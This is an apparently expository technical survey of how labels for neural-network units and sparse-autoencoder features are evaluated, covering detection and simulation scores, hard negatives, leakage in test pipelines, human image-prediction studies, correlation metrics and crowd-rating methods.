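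The researchers compared several ways of choosing the passages. Labels based only on top examples were often concise and described those examples accurately, but they did not capture the rest of the feature's activations. Random samples from a broader set of activating passages gave labels that covered more of the range but sometimes described the strongest examples less well. Sampling from every decile of the activations sometimes produced labels too broad to be meaningful.

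That last failure is to be expected, because a feature's weakest activations may be mostly noise, and a labeller that has to fit every example will fall back on a vague label such as "common words in various contexts". Rare features also have few activations to choose from. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 30% of the features activated no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, which leaves at most 20 activations per decile.

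Paulo and colleagues score each label as a classifier. For a typical SAE feature, activating passages make up less than 0.01% of the text, so a label mostly has to predict whether the feature is active at all. Their detection test gives the judge both activating and inactive passages, so it is sensitive to recall and precision.

Detection is a less strict test than simulation because the judge doesn't have to find the token responsible. In a related test called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Differences between detection and fuzzing scores can show what a label leaves out. If a feature responds to a common word only in certain contexts and the label names just the word, the label may do well in fuzzing and worse in detection.

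These tests are also much cheaper because the judge gives one answer per passage instead of one per token. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with its pipeline and Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Some features have no good label of this kind because their inputs share no simple pattern. Paulo and colleagues describe one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It activates wherever such words are likely to come next. That is hard to describe in terms of the preceding text, and the feature's detection score was only 0.6. For these features, they propose changing the activation and labelling the effect on the output.

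### Why easy negatives inflate a score

A detection score depends on which inactive passages the judge is given. Suppose a feature activates on all passages about cricket and no others, but its label is "sport". Cricket makes up 0.1% of the text and sport makes up 2%. The judge receives 50 cricket passages and 50 random inactive ones, and marks every passage about sport as active. It classifies all the cricket passages correctly and gets only about one of the inactive passages wrong, so its accuracy is about 99%. But the label's precision on the full text is 5%, because 95% of sport passages don't activate the feature.

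Random passages almost never test the boundary between cricket and other sports. If the inactive passages come from football and tennis reports instead, the judge will say yes to all of them and its accuracy will fall to 50%. Researchers call such passages hard negatives.

Delisle and Tan (2026) use a current version of this test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Their labeller gets up to ten top examples plus five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. The judge then gets up to 50 activating passages from across the quartiles and 50 inactive ones, all from articles that were not shown to the labeller. In a harder version, the inactive passages are ones where a different feature with a similar direction is active. This finds pairs of related topics, like football and tennis, without anyone having to know what the feature means.

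The scores below are for random samples of 100 active SAE features per model. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the labels and Mistral-Small-24B judged them. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that the judge rates an activating passage above an inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.77 | 0.67 |
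| Pythia-6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.68 |

With harder negatives, the average fell from 0.79 to 0.68, a loss of about 40% of the labels' advantage over guessing. When the two models swapped roles, the averages were 0.76 and 0.68.

Scores on hard negatives can also be difficult to interpret. An SAE sometimes splits one concept between two features with similar directions, and no short label could then predict which of them will be active on a given passage. A low score might mean that the label is too broad or that the boundary between the features is arbitrary. The score also doesn't estimate precision in ordinary text, because the test set deliberately overrepresents confusing cases. It is most useful alongside the score for random negatives, because a large gap between the two suggests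 that the label names the right general topic and little more.

Testing a random sample of features can also miss problems with the ones researchers care about most. Delisle and Tan ran the same test on the 100 features whose removal most damaged each model's predictions. In GPT-2, these scored 0.47 with random negatives, slightly worse than guessing. They trace this to a single direction with very large activations, which the SAE reconstructs from a different, largely arbitrary set of features each time it is trained. When they trained the SAE without that direction, the most important features scored 0.73. Llama-3.1-8B did not have this problem, and its most important features scored 0.84 with the original SAE.

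### Scores in 2026

Simulation scores have risen a lot since 2023, but the rise doesn't measure progress in labelling because the units, models and excerpts all differ. Van der Ben and colleagues reported average simulation scores between 0.57 and 0.71 for SAE features in Pythia-160M, depending on the text collection, compared with 0.160 for the GPT-2 XL neurons. Their average detection scores were between 0.66 and 0.69.

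Simulation scores depend even more than detection scores on which examples are drawn. On Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues found that redrawing the examples accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten highest on another. Rewording the labels affected simulation and detection scores much less than redrawing the examples did, but it still changed fuzzing scores. An average over hundreds of features may be informative even when a single label's score is close to noise.

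The way a pipeline prepares its examples can also reveal the correct answers. Chen examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random SAE features in GPT-2 small. The activating passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation is on the ninth token, because the pipeline crops the text around it. Answering yes whenever the ninth token is marked, without reading the text, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that had judged the same items averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the pipeline's code. If the marks on inactive passages are placed at random, the ninth-token rule's score falls to 0.880. A rule that uses only the number of marks, and so doesn't depend on where they are placed, scored 0.969.

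The 0.838 is not good evidence for the labels, because the ninth-token rule ignores them and does better. This doesn't prove that the judges used that rule, and they rarely followed it in the few items where it gives the wrong answer. Chen also used simulation scores for 49 features to check whether the cropping changes which features look best, and did not find that it does. The ranking on the stored passages correlated at 0.73 with the ranking on uncropped text.

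Chen found a simpler leak in delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released. It uses the same random seed to draw examples for labelling and testing, so 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature had already been given to the labeller.

To get a cleaner measurement, Chen cut passages from web text at random positions and compared each feature's own label with a label from another feature. The main judge was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its simulation score over the 49 features averaged 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled labels. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the correct labels and 0.019 with shuffled labels. The labels therefore contain information about when the features activate. Jev had scored higher, 0.478, on Neuronpedia's cropped passages, but those passages are also shorter and include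 a larger share of activating text, so cropping may not explain the whole difference.

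## What people can predict from a unit's top images

When a label scores badly, the top examples may have misled the labeller, or the labeller may have summarised good examples badly. Experiments on image classifiers avoid the second problem by leaving out the label. A person studies the images that activate a unit most and least, then decides which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

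### Why prediction is a better test than resemblance

It would be easier to ask people whether the top images have something in common. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students judged whether neurons and SAE features from vision models were interpretable, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes an automatic "clarity" score for how easy it is to see a common theme in the examples. But an obvious theme may not be what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to blue sky and its top images all show birds in flight, people will agree that the images show birds. Ratings like these would also have been high for the random directions in BERT, whose top sentences usually had a theme.

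Researchers can check each prediction against the unit's activation on the new images. Someone who thinks the sky unit responds to birds will wrongly predict that a bird on a lawn activates it more than an empty blue sky. The test reveals this mistake only if the new images include a pair like that one. People don't have to name what a unit responds to, so they can still predict well when it responds to a texture that has no name.

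### Photographs and synthetic images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used this test to compare top photographs with synthetic images. A program makes a synthetic image by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Many researchers expected synthetic images to show more precisely what a unit responds to, because a photograph always contains other things as well.

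In the first experiment, ten people who knew this kind of network judged 45 units in InceptionV1. For each unit, they saw the nine strongest and nine weakest images, either photographs or synthetic ones, and then chose between two new photographs. They were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to 50% without any reference images. The second experiment had 23 participants and 80 units, and varied how many images people saw.

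| Reference images | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest (first experiment) | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest (second experiment) | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest only (second experiment) | 73% | about 65% |

Accuracy barely changed between the experiments with photographs but fell by ten points with synthetic images. The size of the photographs' advantage is therefore uncertain, but participants did better with photographs in every arrangement the researchers tried. The 13 non-experts did about as well as the 10 experts. Participants scored only slightly higher on units hand-picked for clarity than on random ones, and the difference was not significant.

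These results are good evidence that top images carry information about a unit. Labellers probably learn less than the results suggest, though, because they often see only the strongest examples. Accuracy improved when people also saw the weakest images, and three participants said these images were important to their decisions.

Borowski and colleagues also made the choice as easy as they could, to find an upper limit on how helpful the images are. The stronger of the two new photographs ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000 for the unit, and the weaker one ranked in the bottom 20.

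### Covering part of an image

A unit's top photographs may not show which part of the picture activates it. For example, a dog's eyes usually appear with the rest of its face, so it may be unclear whether the unit responds to the eyes or the whole face. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether 323 crowd workers and two experts could tell which part mattered. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding part of it. They placed the patch where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more.

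Participants predicted correctly 67% of the time with synthetic reference images. They did about equally well with top photographs, with a mixture of the two, and with photographs in which the researchers had blurred everything except the patch that mattered most. The last result is surprising because the blurring shows participants exactly which part of each reference image to look at.

People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, because some guessing strategies work for most units. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible gave 63% accuracy, as did always choosing the copy whose patch covered the plainest area. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as accuracy with it minus accuracy without it. By that measure, the synthetic images added 7 points out of a possible 40, while photographs added roughly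 42 out of a possible 50 in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

The comparison is a little unfair, because both copies come from the same photograph and sometimes activate the unit almost equally. People tended to be more accurate when the difference was larger. They did well on one unit that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but their accuracy on most units was close to or just above chance. The patch had a fixed size and shape, so it could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, because the two experts who had designed the experiment did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers.

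### Nine models and less extreme images

Both studies used one network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the paired-image test on nine networks. These ranged from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the nine were first trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The researchers collected 133,310 responses covering 767 units, and 76,000 of the responses passed all the quality checks.

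With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every model tested with both.

The researchers then made the test harder for units from two of the models. In the standard version, the stronger test image ranked between 181st and 200th of the roughly 1.28 million images in the training set. In the harder versions, the test images came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, while the reference images stayed the same. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of images do, but it ranks only around 12,800th. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references people were close to guessing. The units that were easiest to predict in the standard test were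 not reliably the easiest in the harder versions.

Someone can do perfectly on extreme pairs and know almost nothing about the rest of a unit's range. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 if the image contains stripes, plus anything from 0 to 3 depending on how green the image is, and that 1% of images contain stripes. The strongest images all have stripes and the weakest have none, so a viewer who notices only the stripes will get every extreme pair right. If we draw two images at random from the whole dataset, exactly one of them will have stripes about 2% of the time. The viewer will be right on those pairs and guess on the others, for an accuracy of about 51%.

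How much this matters depends on what the label is for. The label "stripes" would be enough to find images that strongly activate the unit, but it would not explain why the unit's output differs between two ordinary landscapes.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair. It would be unfair if a unit's strongest images formed a separate group, with a different cause from its moderate activations, because the reference images would then be irrelevant to the test images. They plotted the activations of 15 random GoogLeNet units, found a single smooth peak for each, and concluded that the test was fair. Their plots are weak evidence for this, because the harder tests used two other networks, and a smooth distribution can still contain different kinds of image at different levels. The weak activations of the Arabic script feature, for example, differed in kind from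 its strong ones. If moderate activations do have a different cause, a name based on the top images will be wrong for them even if the test was unfair.

Even the 80% accuracy on extreme pairs depends partly on the weakest images. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test for two of the nine models but replaced the strongest reference images with ones from the exact middle of the ranking. These show almost nothing about what the unit responds to, so people would have had to guess if the weakest images hadn't helped. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They could work by elimination. If the weakest images all show corn and one of the new images does too, the other is the better choice.

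This effect is too small to explain the original scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but it is large enough to change which model looks more interpretable. ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its own baseline, and ViT-B/32 scored about 26 points above its own.

### Replacing the human judge

Testing people is slow and expensive, and 30 answers per unit give only a rough score. If people's true accuracy on a unit is 80%, chance will often move the measured figure to 73% or 87%. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) replaced human judgements with a measure of image similarity and checked the results against human data. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) developed this into a score for the paired-image test, using a similarity model already tuned to match people's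 judgements of which pictures look alike.

Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new image q and a set of reference images E. E⁺ and E⁻ are the strongest and weakest reference images, and q⁺ and q⁻ are the new images with the higher and lower activation. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α([s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]))

Here σ turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant fitted to a small share of the human scores. If q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strongest images and 0.3 to the weakest, and q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45, the brackets equal 0.3 and −0.1. Their difference is positive, so p is above 0.5. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs.

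The score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.98 for the averages of whole models and 0.80 for single units. The researchers estimated that noise in the human results would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82 for single units. They also used the score to pick the units that should be easiest and hardest in two networks. As predicted, 236 new participants did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores.

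The formula predicts which units people will find easy using only how alike the images look, not what the unit responds to. This suggests that people may be solving the task largely by resemblance too. Similar top images aren't enough for prediction, because the resemblance also has to extend to new images and separate those that activate the unit strongly from those that activate it weakly. But a person could pass the test without identifying the property that drives the unit, as long as that property and the overall look of the images go together.

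A unit can be predictable without being useful to the network. An untrained ResNet-50 already had an average score above chance, apparently because its units depended heavily on colour. The average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell as the network became better at classifying them. Across 835 models and more than 70 million units, the more accurate classifiers also tended to have lower scores. An initial comparison of SAE features with the layers they came from found no systematic difference in this score.

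A similarity score also relies on the top images accurately showing what a unit responds to, but researchers have altered networks so that a unit's top images are misleading while the network performs its task as well as before. More recently, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) gave a paired-image test to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6-Terra, instead of a similarity formula.

### Human studies in 2026

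In newer experiments, people do more than choose between two images. For *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants studied five top images for an SAE feature and then rated its activation in 16 regions of each of ten images, five of them random. This tests people's predictions on ordinary images as well as extreme ones, but completing the task for two features, one for bare branches and one for water, took participants 25 minutes on average.

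Colin and colleagues used a quicker method. They showed people nine photographs that strongly activated an SAE feature, heatmaps marking where it was active, and a synthetic image. Participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. They couldn't answer by elimination because there was no second image to rule out. The trials used 559 images, each paired with the three features that mattered most to the model's prediction for that image, so a test image was not necessarily among those that activated the feature most strongly.

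The median scores for six vision transformers ranged from 71 to 86, on a scale where 50 is chance. People can therefore often tell where a feature will be active in an image they haven't seen. The experiment doesn't show how much of this they learned from the photographs, because everyone also saw the heatmaps and the synthetic image.

In other trials, participants described a feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, with an average rating of 3.68. But they scored lowest on DINOv2 at clicking in the right place, and their descriptions of its features agreed with each other less than those for any other model.

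## ImageNet neurons: scoring a label on all images

In the experiments above, people predicted a unit's activations without a label. With a label, a researcher can go through a whole dataset, mark every image the label fits, and compare the marks with the unit's activations. This can expose mistakes in the label that aren't apparent from the top images.

Suppose a dataset of 10,000 images includes 1,000 dogs, 100 of them dalmatians. Unit A is active only on dalmatians but is labeled "dog". Unit B is active on every dog, slightly more on dalmatians, and is labeled "dalmatian". The top ten images for both units are all dalmatians, so a rater who sees only those images will approve both labels.

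| Unit | Label | Top ten images that fit | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dalmatians only) | dog | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0.30 |
| B (all dogs) | dalmatian | 100% | 10% | 100% | 0.30 |

The label "dog" is too broad for unit A, which does not activate for 900 of the 1,000 dogs. "Dalmatian" is too narrow for unit B, since 900 of the images that activate it show other breeds. Swapping the two labels would make every figure in the table perfect or nearly perfect.

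The last column is the Pearson correlation, which OpenAI also used to score GPT-2 labels. Here it runs over all N images in the dataset:

ρ = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c)

In this formula, aᵢ is the unit's activation on image i, and cᵢ is 1 if the label fits the image and 0 if it doesn't. Their means are μₐ and μ_c, and their standard deviations are σₐ and σ_c. Suppose unit A outputs 1 on dalmatians and 0 on everything else. The average product of the deviations is 0.01 − (0.01 × 0.10) = 0.009, and the standard deviations are 0.0995 and 0.3, so the correlation is 0.009/(0.0995 × 0.3) ≈ 0.30.

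Correlation also depends on how strongly a unit responds. If unit B's activation were twice as high on dalmatians as on other dogs, "dalmatian" would score 0.55 and "dog" 0.96. If it were ten times as high, the scores would be nearly reversed, even though the same 1,000 images activate the unit. As with the GPT-2 labels, strong activations dominate the score, so a label can score well while missing many images that activate the unit weakly.

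### Which scores notice a bad label

Researchers have used many other scores, often without explaining their choice. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 of them by making good labels worse and checking whether the scores fell.

Their Missing Labels Test makes a label too specific by giving each image that fits it a 50% chance of being re-marked as "doesn't fit", so "dog" becomes a random half of the dogs. The Extra Labels Test makes a label too broad by marking random other images as fitting until the total has roughly doubled. To pass, a score must drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. The researchers required this both for real neurons from vision and language models and for idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly.

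The table gives the share of real neurons for which some of the scores noticed the damage:

| Score | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99% | 100% |

Recall fails to detect labels that are too broad, and precision fails to detect many that are too narrow, as with "animal" and "dog" for the pet unit. Precision still fell for 46% of neurons when half the labels were removed at random, because the removal moves it slightly up or down by chance. Five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score, and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Two gave mixed results, and the other eleven failed.

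Most of the failures came from units that are rarely active. Unit A with the label "dog" has an accuracy (the share of images on which the label and the unit agree) of 91%, mainly because 9,000 images contain no dog and don't activate the unit. Its AUC (the AUROC that Delisle and Tan used for SAE features) is 0.95. Among idealised neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall detected the extra labels. The choice of score therefore matters a great deal for SAE features, which are usually active on far fewer inputs.

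Mixing top and random inputs makes even correlation misleading, as it did for the GPT-2 labels. If we score unit A's label on 25 dalmatians and 25 random images, two of which show other dogs, the correlation is 0.92 instead of 0.30.

The results were essentially the same when the researchers replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories, which are a more realistic kind of error. They also compared the scores on neurons whose meaning is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where training assigns each neuron a class. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation did best at 0.88, compared with 0.67 for recall and 0.66 for correlation on top and random inputs.

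Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score. If every dalmatian in a dataset stands on grass and no other image contains grass, the labels "dalmatian" and "grass" fit the same images, so no score computed from those images can distinguish them.

### Estimating a correlation from a small sample

Correlation is expensive to measure. ImageNet, the dataset of labelled photographs behind many image classifiers, has a validation set of 50,000 images. Paying three people to check each image against one label would cost about $600, or $600,000 for 1,000 labels.

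*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimated the correlation from only 90 images per label. A larger version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), used 180 images per label and revised several of the earlier figures.

Choosing the images uniformly at random doesn't work for rare concepts. The validation set has 50 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing no dalmatians. In that case every cᵢ is zero and the correlation is undefined.

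Importance sampling solves this by drawing useful images more often and giving each of them less weight. Suppose a program flags 200 of the 10,000 images in the invented dataset as possible dalmatians, and the 200 include all 100 real ones. We draw 50 images from the flagged 200 and 50 from the other 9,800. This sample should include about 25 dalmatians, compared with about one in a uniform sample of the same size. Each flagged image was 25 times as likely to be drawn as in a uniform sample, so we give it a weight of 1/25. The 25 dalmatians then count as one, and we estimate that 1 in 100 images shows a dalmatian, which is correct.

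In general, if image i has probability qᵢ of being drawn, its weight is (1/N)/qᵢ. Estimates of the correlation vary least when qᵢ is proportional to the size of the image's own contribution:

qᵢ ∝ |(aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c)|

This favours images that fit the label and strongly activate the unit. The researchers don't know cᵢ before they ask the raters, so they substitute an estimate from SigLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image. In the 2026 version, they also spread a fifth of the sampling probability evenly over all images, so that every image has some chance of being sampled.

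A poor guess by SigLIP makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. In the example, an image outside the flagged group has a weight of 1.96, so one overlooked dalmatian there would count as much as 49 flagged ones. *Beyond Top Activations* reports the size of this effect in a simulation with 2,048 ResNet-50 neurons, 180 images per neuron and no rater errors. For the half of the neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, the estimated correlation was off by an average of 9% of its true value, compared with 68% for uniform sampling. For concepts that SigLIP could barely recognise, the error was 26.8% with its guidance and 27.1% with uniform sampling, so the guidance barely helped. The researchers estimated the overall saving at about 30 times in 2025 and about 13 times in 2026.

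### Combining ratings that are often wrong

Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a label with 15 images and selected the images it fit. To measure the raters' error rate, the researchers ran a trial with labels taken from ImageNet's own classes and broader categories, and compared the answers with the dataset's annotations. The error rate was 13% in 2025, with five neurons, and 23% in 2026, with ten.

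Either rate is a serious problem for a rare concept. If a single rater with a 13% error rate checked all 10,000 images in the invented dataset, they would correctly mark 87 dalmatians and wrongly mark 1,287 other images. The correlation between the label "dalmatian" and a unit that responds to all the dalmatians and nothing else would then fall from 1 to 0.21.

The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to turn each image's ratings into a probability that the label fits. In terms of odds, with an error rate of η, the rule is

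odds after the ratings = odds before × ((1 − η)/η)^(yes − no)

where "yes" and "no" are the numbers of raters giving each answer. With η = 0.13, every yes multiplies the odds by 6.7 and every no divides them by 6.7. The 2025 version started from a 1% chance that a label fits a given image. Two yes answers raise this to 31%, and a yes and a no leave it at 1%. A majority vote would have treated the two yes answers as certain.

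The researchers also ran the calculation with SigLIP's estimate for each image as the starting probability. This predicted the true correlation more accurately in their trial, but it makes the scores depend heavily on SigLIP as well as on the human raters. If SigLIP's estimate is 50%, two yes answers raise it to 98%. If it is 99.9%, the highest value the researchers allowed, two no answers lower it only to 96%.

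The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but two people looking at the same ambiguous picture may well make the same mistake. A model the researchers tried in which the error rate varied between images did slightly worse than one with a single rate.

Raters in the main study may have been less reliable than those in the trial. *Beyond Top Activations* measures their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.40 in the trial, but 0.27 for labels of ResNet-50 neurons and 0.19 for labels of neurons in a vision transformer. Three of the researchers rated a sample of the trial images and reached 0.77, so careless or inexpert answers probably caused much of the disagreement. Unclear labels, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", also caused some of it.

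### Five ways to label a neuron

The main study covered 100 random neurons from a late layer of each of two ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Five methods each labelled every neuron, giving 1,000 labels. In 2025, two raters checked 90 images per label, for a total of $720. In 2026, three raters checked 180 images per label, for $2,160.

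The five methods were those that had done best in an automated comparison, and each was limited to one concept per neuron. Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect use an image-text model to choose from a list of concepts. INVERT chooses from ImageNet's classes and groups of classes. The other two use language models. Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) writes a description from the top images, and MAIA is an agent that can also generate or edit images to test possible descriptions.

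| Method | Activations it tries to explain | 2025 | 2026, SigLIP's starting estimates | 2026, same starting estimate for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Whole range | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Mainly the highest | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| INVERT | Ranking of all images | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| MAIA | Mainly the highest | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| DnD | Mainly the highest | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

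These are average correlations over both networks. The 2025 column also averages the results with and without SigLIP's starting estimates, so it isn't directly comparable with either 2026 column.

Linear Explanations came first in every version, but two of the four researchers, Oikarinen and Weng, had invented it. This is less of a concern because they had also invented CLIP-Dissect, and three of the four had worked on DnD, which came last in the main 2026 results. A bigger concern is that Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose its labels. When the starting estimates also come from SigLIP, they may be biased towards those labels.

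The last column removes that advantage, although SigLIP still guided the choice of images. Linear Explanations was significantly better than INVERT, MAIA and DnD on both networks, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.043. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not significant on either network (p = 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for ViT-B/16). The researchers used a test for two independent groups, although all the methods labelled the same neurons. Comparing the scores neuron by neuron would probably have been more sensitive, so the lead over CLIP-Dissect may still be real.

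A test that doesn't score labels by correlation provides some support. For each class in three other image datasets, the researchers found the ResNet-50 neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the class name, then measured how well that neuron picked out images of the class. Labels from Linear Explanations led to the best neurons on all three datasets. The margin over CLIP-Dissect was small, with an average AUC of 0.787 against 0.763 on one dataset and 0.727 against 0.726 on another. The test did not include MAIA.

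The language-model methods did poorly for the time they take to run. The researchers estimate that MAIA would need about 255 hours to label a layer of ResNet-50, compared with five minutes for CLIP-Dissect and an hour for Linear Explanations. The researchers changed the language models, replacing GPT-3.5 with Llama 3.1-8B in DnD and an early GPT-4 with GPT-4o in MAIA. They argue that neither change should have hurt the results, citing earlier tests in which an older Llama model did at least as well as GPT-3.5 in DnD. Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4o are old by 2026 standards, and a current model might write better labels from the same images.

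### Are labels from top images too specific?

The researchers give two reasons for the language models' low scores. Methods that focus on top images produce labels too specific to describe lower activations, and their labels vary more in quality from neuron to neuron. In the researchers' examples, MAIA's "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" was the best label for one ResNet-50 neuron, but some of MAIA's other labels were too specific or named the wrong concept.

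The first reason is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. A low correlation can't show whether a label is too specific or too broad. Units A and B, for example, both scored 0.30 with opposite mistakes. Precision and recall would show the difference, because overly specific labels should have high precision and low recall, but the study reports neither measure.

The explanation only partly accounts for the ranking of the methods. CLIP-Dissect also relies mostly on highly activating images, yet it came second. INVERT compares activations across all images and scored lower. Its labels may still be too specific, because it selects them with a version of AUC that failed the Missing Labels Test. A method can therefore favor narrow labels even when it uses all images.

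The automated comparison that selected the five methods is a closer test, because it included two related methods that use the same list of concepts. One explains a neuron's highest activations with a combination of up to three concepts, such as "cat or dog". The other splits the activations into five levels and explains each separately. Covering the whole range raised the average correlation only from 0.140 to 0.151 on ResNet-50 and from 0.047 to 0.057 on ViT-B/16, using up to 15 concepts. With one concept per level, the average correlation on ResNet-50 fell to 0.099. The list contained few animal species, which may have lowered both methods' scores on ImageNet.

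Linear Explanations also has a version that uses ImageNet's class labels instead of SigLIP. On ResNet-50, this version scored 0.179 in the automated comparison, slightly below INVERT (0.187) and CLIP-Dissect (0.190), so fitting the whole range of activations doesn't seem to have been enough to put the method ahead on that network. The SigLIP version scored 0.241. Its larger vocabulary may have helped, or the comparison may have favoured it because SigLIP was also used to judge the explanations. On ViT-B/16, the class-label version scored 0.270, well ahead of INVERT (0.134) and CLIP-Dissect (0.185), which is better evidence for fitting the whole range.

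Even the best average, 0.21, is low. This is partly because of rater errors and partly because each label was limited to one concept, while many of the neurons are polysemantic. One ResNet-50 neuron responded to both trains and invertebrates, so a label for only one of them would be too specific. When Linear Explanations could combine several concepts, its score in the automated comparison rose from 0.241 to 0.377 on ResNet-50 and from 0.297 to 0.349 on ViT-B/16. A few neurons were easy to describe with one concept. One in ViT-B/16 seemed to respond only to mountain goats and ibex, and labels for several neurons in that network had correlations above 0.5.

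Oikarinen and colleagues expect language-model methods to do better on SAE features because these more often have a single meaning that the top images can show. They didn't test any SAE features.

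## Birds and cars: separating properties that appear in the same images

Photographs of birds can make it hard to tell which property a feature responds to, as when dalmatians always stand on grass, but the overlap is subtler. A bird's spread tail is easiest to see in flight, so a feature whose top images all show pale tails on flying birds might respond to the colour of the tail, its shape or the bird's pose. *From Activation to Intervention* shows two SAE features that are active in almost the same places on almost the same images, although one seems to respond to whether a pattern is present and the other to how dense it is.

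More top images from the same dataset may not show which of two properties a feature responds to. Suppose a feature responds to white tail feathers, and 99% of the birds that show them are flying. A random sample of 30 images of these birds would show only flying birds 74% of the time. The chance is higher for top images if flight spreads the tail, because images with more white then rank first. If every white-tailed bird in the dataset is flying, more images from it can't separate the feathers from flight.

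### Redrawing a photograph with the feature turned up

One way to separate properties that appear in the same images is to change the feature and see what happens to the picture. *From Activation to Intervention* does this with two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Each divides a photograph into 256 patches and represents every patch as 1,024 numbers. An SAE on the second-to-last layer rewrites these numbers using 16,384 features, of which about 32 are active on a typical patch.

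Let x be the numbers for one patch, f the feature's activation there, and d the feature's direction. To multiply the activation by γ, the researchers replace x with

x′ = x + (γ − 1) f d

If f is 10, setting γ to 0 subtracts 10d, which removes the feature. Setting γ to 1 leaves the patch unchanged, and setting γ to 4 adds 30d.

The formula adds the difference between two SAE reconstructions of the patch, one from before f is changed and one from after. The two differ only in the feature's own term, so all the other terms cancel. Using the changed reconstruction directly would be simpler, but an SAE never reconstructs its input perfectly, so the result would include errors unrelated to the feature.

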